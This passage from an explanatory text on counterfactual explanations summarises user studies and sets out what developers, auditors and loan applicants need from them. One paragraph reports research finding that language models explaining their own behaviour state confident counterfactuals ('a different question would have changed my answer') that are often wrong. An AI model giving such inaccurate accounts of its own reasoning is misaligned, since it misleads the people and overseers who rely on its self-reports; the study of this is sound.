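Sixt and colleagues showed their invented animals to 240 people and asked which properties mattered to the network. One group saw counterfactuals, and another saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted by the network's score. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, the counterfactual group was right 84.5 per cent of the time and the other group 80.8 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

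The averages combine two opposite effects. Counterfactuals helped people notice that the network used colour (82 per cent against 59), but made them worse at recognising that the background was irrelevant (79 per cent against 96). The counterfactuals had changed the background very slightly. Of the 21 people who said they noticed this, 12 concluded that the background mattered, so they took a small change in a few examples as evidence that the network relied on the background in general.

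Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Some saw a counterfactual with a single new value for each changed feature, and others saw one with a range of values. Only the people who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than people who saw no explanation. But accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of counterfactual, so the study doesn't establish that ranges are better.

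When the participants later tried to guess the model's predictions for new houses, none of the explanations helped. People who had seen ranges still left the decision to the model more often, at least when they had all the information about the house. This did them no harm because the model's errors were generally smaller than theirs, but the same trust in a worse model would hurt their results.

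A more accurate explanation may not solve this problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) examines explanations that highlight the important parts of an input and reports that more accurate ones did not necessarily help people predict the model's behavior. The task used a simple rule, and the result may not hold for counterfactuals.

When a language model explains its own behaviour, it may describe a flip that would not happen, because it can claim that a different question would have changed its answer without anyone testing that question. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), other language models predicted how a model would respond to altered prompts, with and without its explanation. The original explanations did not improve the predictions. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific,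 confident counterfactuals that were often wrong, as running the altered prompts would have shown.

### What each user needs

A developer who wants to find faults should look at both unfiltered and plausible counterfactuals, since each can reveal features the model relies on that the other misses. To test an odd result, the developer can change the suspicious feature in many cases, count the flips and check their direction, then retrain the model without the feature and see whether it makes fewer errors. The developer can also plant a shortcut in a copy of the training data to check whether the chosen method would find it.

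An auditor can't rely on explanations that the company supplies, or on a search method that the company knows in advance. The auditor needs to run the model directly, start from several slightly different versions of each form, and use more than one search method. If two groups need equal changes when the search starts from the original forms, but unequal changes when it starts from the altered ones, the original result may mask a difference in how the model treats the groups. To show that a model never uses some feature, the auditor needs a proof or direct access to the model's workings, because a few counterfactuals that leave the feature unchanged are not enough.

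The person affected needs a different explanation depending on whether she wants to contest the decision or get a better one. To contest it, the loan applicant needs to know that her pets affected the decision, because the bank shouldn't have counted them. If she wants to reapply, she needs a change she can make that will help her repay the loan, not just get the model to approve her. The change should also be large enough that she would still be approved after a small revision of the model.

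The usual measures of quality poorly predict which counterfactuals an applicant will find useful. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals. The ratings correlated only weakly with seven standard measures, including the size of the change and its closeness to real cases, and combining the measures didn't reliably help. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) did better in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* by modelling how individuals choose between changes. Their model predicted with 84 per cent accuracy which counterfactuals 41 people would prefer in realistic credit applications. A bank could therefore ask the applicant whether it would be easier for her to save €7,500 or to earn €10,000 more, and search for a counterfactual that fits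 her answer.
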